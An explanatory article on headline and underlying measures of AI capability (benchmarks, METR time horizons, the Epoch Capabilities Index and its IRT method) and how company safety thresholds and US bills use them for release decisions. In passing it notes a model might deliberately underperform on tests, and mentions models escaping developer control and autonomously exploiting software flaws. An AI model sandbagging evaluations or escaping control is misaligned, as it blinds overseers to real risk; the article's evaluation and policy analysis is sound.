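# Headline and underlying measures of AI capability progress, and how to choose between them for release and deployment decisions

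## What headline and underlying measures of AI capability are

A measure of AI capability is a number that represents how well an AI model performs. People can use it to compare models with each other or with a preset limit. Companies, outside evaluators and governments use such numbers to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, and to judge how fast the field is moving. There are usually several numbers for the same model, and they are not always consistent. The *headline measure* is the single figure a publisher puts forward, with every component counted according to the publisher's rules. An *underlying measure* is meant to show lasting progress by excluding temporary disturbances. Both terms come from inflation statistics, where their meanings are fairly settled, but they have no settled meaning in AI, and people use "underlying" for at least three different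 things.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Most of these numbers start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One of the best-known older benchmarks is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 exam covering subjects from history and genetics to international law. Lee (2026) tracks MMLU scores over time in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Scores then largely stopped rising because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits the score a model can legitimately reach to about 93%. From 2024 on, the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise.

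MMLU has become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high on it for their scores to distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that models of widely different ability can all score near 0%, or all near 100%, so a benchmark can only be used to distinguish models that score in between. Models tend to pass through that middle range quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years.

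Researchers respond by writing harder tests. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on it. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. But we can't tell from the percentages alone how 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam compares with 90% on MMLU, so each new test interrupts the record of progress.

METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, got around this by putting easy and hard tasks into one test with a common unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs, as Anthropic notes in a passage that Ftrain reposted. METR hired programmers and timed them to get the human task times. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-5 had one of 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one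 of about 12 hours.

This test also became saturated, though in a different way. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few were left to show the upper limit of its ability, and the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone with the right skills who is willing to take a month off to do it.

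When a model has nearly maxed out a test, its score is evidence that the model is at least that capable, but very weak evidence that it is no more capable. This is a serious problem for release decisions. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, observes that developers defend a release partly by citing an upper bound on the model's risk.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

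A composite index is one number computed from the results of many benchmarks. Its main advantage is that it can continue as old tests saturate and new ones are introduced, because some models have results on both and an index maker can use them to link the old scores to the new. An index also depends less on the quirks of any one test.

Two frequently cited public indices combine benchmark results in different ways. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, with weights chosen by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 uses nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and gives each category 25% of the weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models that have results on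 several benchmarks, rather than setting weights by hand. A model gets a higher ECI by doing better on the harder benchmarks.

An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI values. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, which makes it possible to measure the pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

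Combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. If a developer tunes a model for popular benchmarks, its ECI comes out too high, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively than others. A specialist model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

### Headline and core inflation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks what households pay through the consumer price index. Headline inflation, the rise in the whole index, was 7.5% in the year to January 2022, and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 6%, according to Marketplace's *Why do we care about "core" inflation?* (2022). The bureau has kept the core series since 1957. Food and energy prices looked especially volatile when economists first developed core measures, so leaving them out promised a less noisy picture. Economists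 often call the result "underlying" or "trend" inflation, as St. Louis Fed's *Measuring Inflation* (2024) explains, and some prefer statistical alternatives such as trimmed means, which drop whichever prices are moving most at the time.

A central bank watches both headline and core inflation. Headline inflation matters because households buy food and fuel, and because the Federal Reserve's official target refers to a headline index (a broader one than the consumer price index). Core inflation helps to show what is driving the total. In May 2024 headline inflation was below core, so an analyst could infer that falling food and energy prices were holding the total down. According to the St. Louis Fed article, core inflation predicts future inflation about as well as other measures or better, but anyone who wants a forecast should make one using all the information available. The San Francisco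 Fed cites a warning that a rise in demand may appear first in certain sensitive prices, so analysts who look only at core and ignore those prices as "volatile" may miss the early signal.

AI researchers use these terms only by analogy with inflation. AI has no official core index, and there is no agreement on which benchmarks one should exclude, as core inflation excludes food and energy. Anyone who refers to "underlying" AI progress therefore has to say which kind they mean.

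### Three meanings of "underlying"

The measure most similar to core inflation is a filtered index, which is the headline index recalculated without its volatile components. A volatile component is a benchmark whose score moves for reasons other than a lasting change in capability. For example, the Artificial Analysis index gives 5% of its weight to a model's hallucination rate, counted so that fewer made-up answers earn a higher score. Suppose a model scores 60 on everything else, and an update makes it more likely to guess, raising its hallucination rate from 10% to 50%. Its score on this component falls from 90 to 50, and the headline index falls from 61.5 to 59.5. If an analyst drops the component and scales up the other weights, the filtered index is 60 both before and after the update.

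Whether 60 is the better number depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether the model has improved at coding and science may well want the filter. A hospital choosing a model to answer staff questions should not use it, because it needs to know how readily the model guesses. Calling a component volatile is a judgement, and there is a much shorter record to base it on for AI benchmarks than for petrol prices.

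"Underlying" can also refer to a hidden ability, which an analyst estimates from benchmark scores because nobody can observe it directly. The ECI is an estimate of this kind. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and describes what it measures as a "broad, underlying capability". In Epoch AI's example, a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. It does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well on the rest.

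The ECI is both a headline measure, because it is the figure Epoch AI publishes, and an underlying one, because it estimates hidden ability. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings, which come from head-to-head contests between models, but only because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. (Artificial Analysis keeps one such benchmark and converts the rating to a 0–1 scale.) Since Epoch AI does not exclude these benchmarks for volatility, the ECI is not a core index in the inflation sense. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when results for other models arrive, even though the model itself has not changed.

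The remaining sense, which has no counterpart in price statistics, refers to a measurement taken earlier in training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They later use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text before that later training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that pretraining gives a model its latent abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes shared limits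 on AI development based partly on perplexity.

Pretraining loss can stay nearly flat while a composite index rises. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, but their scores on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's own version of the ECI, were 130, 132.9 and 140.5, a gain of more than 10 points. These figures come from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Both measures are valid, but the AECI covers the finished model, including what a developer adds after pretraining, which the loss does not measure.

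The inflation analogy does not extend to pretraining loss. Headline and core inflation come from the same prices in the same unit, so an economist can subtract one from the other and attribute the difference to food and energy. The same subtraction works for an AI index and a filtered version of it. Pretraining loss is not a component of the ECI or the AECI and has a different unit, so subtraction cannot explain a disagreement between the loss and either index. Even two losses may not be comparable because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers use different evaluation texts.

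### Which models, and which benchmarks

Two figures produced by the same method can also differ because they cover different models. In early December 2026, the best publicly available model on the AECI was Claude Fable 5.2, at 179.4. Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, on the day Kaplan's article appeared, that Anthropic also had an internal model at 186.3. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point step between two successive releases, Fable 5 (169.9) and Fable 5.1 (174.6). So "the best Claude model" had two correct scores, one for what the public could use and one for what Anthropic's staff could use. A reader who sees only released models will substantially underestimate the company's frontier.

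Test conditions can also differ without readers noticing. Kaplan's charts include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. This makes the 3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 hard to interpret.

The choice of benchmarks matters too, and the ECI and AECI are easy to confuse because their names are so alike. The AECI uses the same general method but includes benchmarks that are not publicly available, so its numbers are not the public ECI's numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes Anthropic saying as much about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview rose clearly above the earlier trend. On the public ECI, outside estimates put it on trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the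 start of an AI acceleration?*

Part of the difference may lie in whose models the trend line includes. Mowshowitz reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models only. Compared with other companies' models, it moved Claude from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it was, but concludes that the trend did break, because Claude models had always done relatively poorly on the ECI and so should be compared with earlier Claude models. The names had already caused trouble, and Anthropic (2026) revised its report on the model a day after publication to distinguish its internal version of the index from the public leaderboard.

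## Stating the decision before choosing the measure

Claude Mythos Preview had several defensible scores at once, and which one matters depends on the decision. The first step is therefore to write the decision down, preferably before anyone has seen a score. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. "Should we offer this model to the public in June, with the safeguards we have now?" specifies an action, a date and a group of users, which rules out many measures. Writing the question first also makes it harder to pick whichever measure favours a release.

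The date of a decision alone can rule out a measure. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour and six weeks before it announced the model. An index that covers only announced models would have come too late for that decision.

The next step is to ask whether the decision depends on a level of general capability, the pace of progress, or one dangerous skill. Company safety policies contain *capability thresholds* of all three kinds. These are levels of capability or rates of progress at which the company should add safeguards, review or delay.

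### A level of general capability

In their policies, companies use general capability mostly to decide whether a model needs a closer look. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, Google first checks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", partly with general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a fresh risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

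A composite index is well suited to this kind of screening. If it raises a false alarm, the company does some unnecessary testing. A missed alarm is worse, but fairly unlikely for models well behind the frontier. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how a developer can clear such a model by showing that it scores consistently lower than one already judged safe. Even then, two models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow area that matters for weapons. A low score may also mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

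Other level thresholds are much more demanding, and they describe a job instead of a score. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower bar for its "High" level of AI self-improvement: the model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Neither company's table of thresholds contains an index score. A high score makes it more plausible that a model could do these jobs, but someone still has to try the model on the work. (OpenAI's proposed limits based on pretraining loss would be level thresholds too, though on a quite different measure.)

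### A pace of progress

Anthropic's policy has a second way to reach the same AI research threshold, based on the pace of progress. Part of the test is whether the company would "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", which Anthropic defines as two years of baseline progress in one year. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined "effective scaleup" is 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not 18-fold. On an evenly scaled index that normally rises 10 points a year, a doubled pace would mean a rise of 20 points.

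To meet the condition, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. An analyst who compared the latest models with an unusually slow year could find that the rate of progress on an index had doubled even though the condition was not met.

The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. An index can only show a faster pace after several models have come out, when the acceleration may already be well under way. A forecast can be made earlier, but it depends more on judgement.

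It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An index does not show the cause, because its slope could be the same whether a company doubled its pace just by buying more chips or by having AI do the research.

Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in capabilities, which does not necessarily double when productivity does. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is constant or slowing because other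 sources of progress are weakening. Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, since the trend might simply continue. A staff survey showing large productivity gains therefore cannot establish whether the threshold has been crossed, although it may help explain a rise already seen in an index. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI also has a pace test, but with a different threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If automation tripled the pace from a baseline that both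 companies accepted, it would meet Anthropic's numerical condition but not OpenAI's. An analyst asking whether AI progress has accelerated therefore needs to specify the multiple, the baseline and the length of time.

OpenAI calls the research-scientist test a leading indicator and the pace test a lagging one. OpenAI's policy for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it waited for the pace test alone, it might keep developing such a model for months.

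Some decisions about pace need much less precision. Google may test its models more often if progress is fast enough to erode its safety margin. A rough estimate of the slope is enough for that, because reacting to a false signal would only mean running a few extra tests.

### One dangerous skill

Weapons thresholds usually specify who is using the model as well as what it can do. Anthropic's lower chemical and biological threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI also asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared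 with the tools available in 2021.

"Counterfactual" here means the difference the model makes. A biology exam taken by the model alone doesn't measure this, because a novice might fail to use a correct answer, or might have found it without the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes two more direct approaches. In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts identify what currently stops people from causing harm, such as a lack of laboratory skills, and evaluators test whether the model removes that obstacle. In a *threat simulation*, people attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of the task, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates. The simulation depends less on experts identifying the right obstacle, but it takes more time and people.

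Cybersecurity thresholds can leave out the human, because a model can carry out an attack by itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. This wording is from the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

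Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2026 Google added lower "Tracked" levels for some of these risks. Google runs safety tests to look for signs that a model is approaching a level, so that it can respond before the model gets there.

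Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz criticised the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that OpenAI and Google both treat cyber as a core test. He also objected that nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. Anthropic justifies the looser design by arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Readers therefore cannot assume that a model below all of a company's thresholds is safe to release, or that a model above one will stay unreleased.

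### The same distinctions in US bills

No federal law yet contains thresholds like these, but Congress has several proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

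The third proposal, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need a measure of pace that works across companies. The measure would probably have to include models that companies use only internally, since a developer could otherwise slow its public releases while continuing its research at full speed. A regulator would get little help from a bioweapons skills test in enforcing this limit, or from a measure of pace in deciding whether to block a particular model.

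Anthropic's own draft bill is much narrower. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that these conditions were met, and a high index score would not establish any of them.

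### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows why a general index rarely settles a release decision. In the introduction to its safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives the model's cybersecurity skill as the main reason for not releasing it generally. The abstract describes the reason more broadly, as a "large increase in capabilities". The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Attackers could use that ability as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

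Anthropic also states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. After assessing the model against the policy's thresholds, it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even with a general release. It attributed the model's above-trend gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It also judged that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

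So the index was relevant to the question about automated research, but the restriction depended on a different question. Anyone who relied only on the on-trend estimates from the public ECI would have seen no reason to restrict the model. Even an above-trend score would not have shown whether the extra ability was in cyberattacks or in something harmless, such as reading charts. If cybersecurity makes up 5% of a weighted average, a jump from 30 to 90 on the cyber component adds 3 points to the total, the same as a 3-point improvement on every component.

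A direct test of the dangerous skill does not settle the release decision by itself either. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on cyber evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, after more testing, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

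Anthropic and OpenAI each found that one of their models had exceptional cyber skills, but they made opposite choices about general access. Both may have been right, since the models and circumstances differed. Their choices show that a release decision needs evidence about safeguards as well as capability. A skill test indicates how strong an attack a misused model could help with, but a separate test is needed to see whether the safeguards would prevent that misuse.

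### Matching measures to decisions

| Decision | What it turns on | Suitable measure | Error the measure invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this new version need a full safety assessment? | General level | Composite index, compared with the last model assessed | Missing a jump in one skill that barely moves the total |
| Could AI replace a company's researchers? | General level, applied to a job | Trials on the company's real research work, including costs | Assuming that success on separate tasks means the model can do the whole job |
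| Has automation doubled the pace of progress? | Pace and its cause | Index slope over several model generations, with evidence about staff, computing power and automation | Crediting AI with a rise that came from more chips, or noticing the change too late |
| Should a government limit how fast capabilities grow? | Pace across companies | One index with the same rules for every developer, including internal models | Mistaking delayed releases or tuning for the tests for a real change in pace |
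| Could a novice use the model to make a known biological weapon? | One skill, with a human user | Bottleneck tests, then trials with and without the model | Testing the wrong obstacle, or treating exam knowledge as practical help |
| Could the model attack well-defended systems by itself? | One skill, without a human user | Cyber tests on realistic targets, with good tools | Underrating the model because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time |
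| Should the company release the model to everyone? | Dangerous skills and safeguards | Tests of each relevant skill, plus attempts to defeat the safeguards | Treating a low general score as proof of safety, or a high one as proof of danger |

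## Building an index by estimating difficulty and ability together

Epoch AI builds the ECI by estimating benchmark difficulty and model ability together from the same table of scores. These estimates determine how much each benchmark influences the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It is a form of item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. Educational testers developed IRT to compare students who had taken different exams, and the same problem arises when comparing AI models that were tested on different benchmarks.

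### A table with most cells empty

The index is built from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the index with more benchmarks in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) and could fill only 6% of its table, or about six scores per test-taker. People have little reason to fill the gaps, because a 2023 model would score close to zero on the hardest recent tests and a 2026 model close to 100% on the oldest.

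Because so many scores are missing, a simple average of each model's scores would be badly misleading. In Epoch AI's early data, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard ones. Averaging only those two scores would put Qwen2.5-Coder 32B far ahead of GPT-5, a much stronger model. To correct for this, an index maker needs to know how hard each test is. But the only evidence of a test's difficulty is how well models do on it, which also depends on how good the models are. IRT therefore estimates test difficulty and model ability together.

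### The formula

The ECI uses one equation to predict the score of any model on any benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

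On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.139 per point, a model at 145 should score 50%. For a model at 150, α(C − D) is 0.139 × 5 = 0.695, and the formula gives 67%. A model at 155 should score 80%, and a model at 160 should score 89%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1 for these models, so they double with every five points. The expected score rises by less with each step, first by 17 percentage points, then 13, then 9.

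The doubling depends on this slope, not on the ECI point itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks, WeirdML (machine-learning coding) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. The table adds the example above for comparison.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | Effect of five points on the odds |
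|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 | × 1.5 |
| Worked example | 0.139 | 33% | 67% | about 20 | × 2 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 | × 2.9 |

The slope reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains the trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models very well near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. If they range from easy to very hard, the test works for many more models, but the results are noisier because only a few questions suit any one model.

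### How one model links two tests

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.139. Model A took only the old test, Model C took only the new one, and both scored 50%. We can't tell from those two scores alone which model is better.

Model B took both tests, scoring 80% on the old one and 20% on the new one. On the old test, B's odds of a correct answer were 4 to 1 and A's were 1 to 1. That difference is two doublings, so B is ten points above A. On the new test, B's odds were 1 to 4, so B is ten points below that test's difficulty. C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty. C is therefore ten points above B and twenty above A, although A and C never took the same test.

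The comparison between A and C depends on how accurately B's scores link the two tests. If B scored 20% on the new test through bad luck and 30% would better reflect its ability, B is about six points below the new test's difficulty rather than ten. C's estimated lead over A then falls to 16 points, as does the lead of every other model at C's level that has taken only the new test. With a dozen linking models, errors like this partly cancel out. One linking model is also too few to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed.

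Linking also requires the tests to rank models in broadly the same order. Epoch AI found high agreement between benchmarks and gives this as its reason for using a single capability number. Some models, however, are better or worse at coding than their overall score suggests.

### Fitting everything at once

A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. In the original version, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. The program then took a few seconds to adjust them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The predictions matched the data fairly well, with an average R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

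The program receives no release dates, computing budgets or company names, so if newer models get higher ECIs, the rise comes from their scores and not from an upward trend built into the method. An index with a built-in trend would be of little use for estimating the pace of progress.

In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry introduced in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The program now produces thousands of sets of values that plausibly explain the same scores, instead of one best-fitting set. An AI model's ECI is its average across these sets, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

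Epoch AI also wanted to compare two models directly. Each set contains a value for every model, so an analyst can count how often one model's value is higher than another's. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. If two models took the same benchmark, uncertainty about its difficulty moves both their values up or down together, so one can be higher in nearly every set even though the intervals overlap.

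The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that noise is greatest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they would differ by about 6 points when it is 90%.

Difficulty estimates are less reliable for new benchmarks. Hardly any model does well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where they provide little information about how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. As stronger models take such a benchmark, its estimated difficulty can fall, and so can the index scores of models that took it earlier.

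### What an ECI point is

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Someone has to choose the zero and the unit, as the inventors of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales did.

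Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale for its public index, the ECI, so that these two models score 130 and 150. An ECI point is therefore one-twentieth of the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a model at 160 is half that gap above GPT-5.

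Ratios between ECI values don't show how much better one model is than another, because they depend on the scale used. GPT-5's ECI is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but on the paper's scale its value was 46% higher.

The two anchor models have no error bars because Epoch AI holds them at 130 and 150 in every one of the plausible sets, not because anyone knows their capability exactly. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors, and any error in the gap between them stretches or squeezes the rest of the scale. If the gap turned out to be a tenth smaller than Epoch AI had thought, while a later model's lead over GPT-5 stayed the same in raw units, that model would move from 180 to about 183. Models close to the anchors would barely move, so the effect is largest at today's frontier.

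### Which benchmarks end up counting most

Even without hand-set weights, benchmarks have very unequal influence on the ECI. For a model that scores about 50% on both, one ECI point is worth about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. A chance error of 5 percentage points would therefore shift the capability estimate from ARC-AGI by one ECI point and the estimate from WeirdML by two and a half. If the two tests were equally noisy, a statistician combining these estimates would give ARC-AGI about seven times as much weight, because the weights depend on the square of how much each score changes per ECI point.

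A benchmark also loses influence as it saturates. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. These margins assume equal noise at every score, but real scores vary less near the top, according to the post. Under Epoch AI's assumption about noise, the same arithmetic would give a margin of roughly 1.7 at 95%, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

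So the effective weights differ from model to model. GSM8K helps rank models from 2023 but contributes very little to a comparison of frontier models. At the frontier, a few hard benchmarks with steep slopes may largely determine which model is ahead. A reader who wants to understand a new record should look at those scores first.

Human choices also affect the weights indirectly. Standard IRT uses the answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses one overall score for each benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. A model's answers to MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore enter the index as a single score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count about twice as much, although the underlying answers are the same. The current index has separate entries for two groups of FrontierMath problems,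 for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Adding more coding tests would similarly tilt the index towards coding, even if nobody had decided that coding should count for more.

### The current rules

The public index has grown from 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 to 59, and it gives scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from independent leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Developers may report only flattering results, but Epoch AI and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias by publishing unflattering results too.

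Before fitting the model, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because it is 60% of the way from 25% to 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems, which left a maximum score of 57%, so a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%.

To receive an index score, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and the Bayesian version requires at least four of those results to fall between 10% and 90% after these adjustments. Once a model qualifies, its results close to 0% or 100% also enter the calculation. The 10% to 90% requirement could delay a score for an exceptionally strong model, because testers would first have to find four benchmarks on which it did not score close to 100%.

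Epoch AI has also changed how it treats a model's settings. Many models can be set to think more or less before they answer, and Epoch AI at first rated each setting as a separate model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 in its ordinary mode and 142.5 with a large thinking budget. Epoch AI now gives each model one ECI, based on its highest score on each benchmark under any setting.

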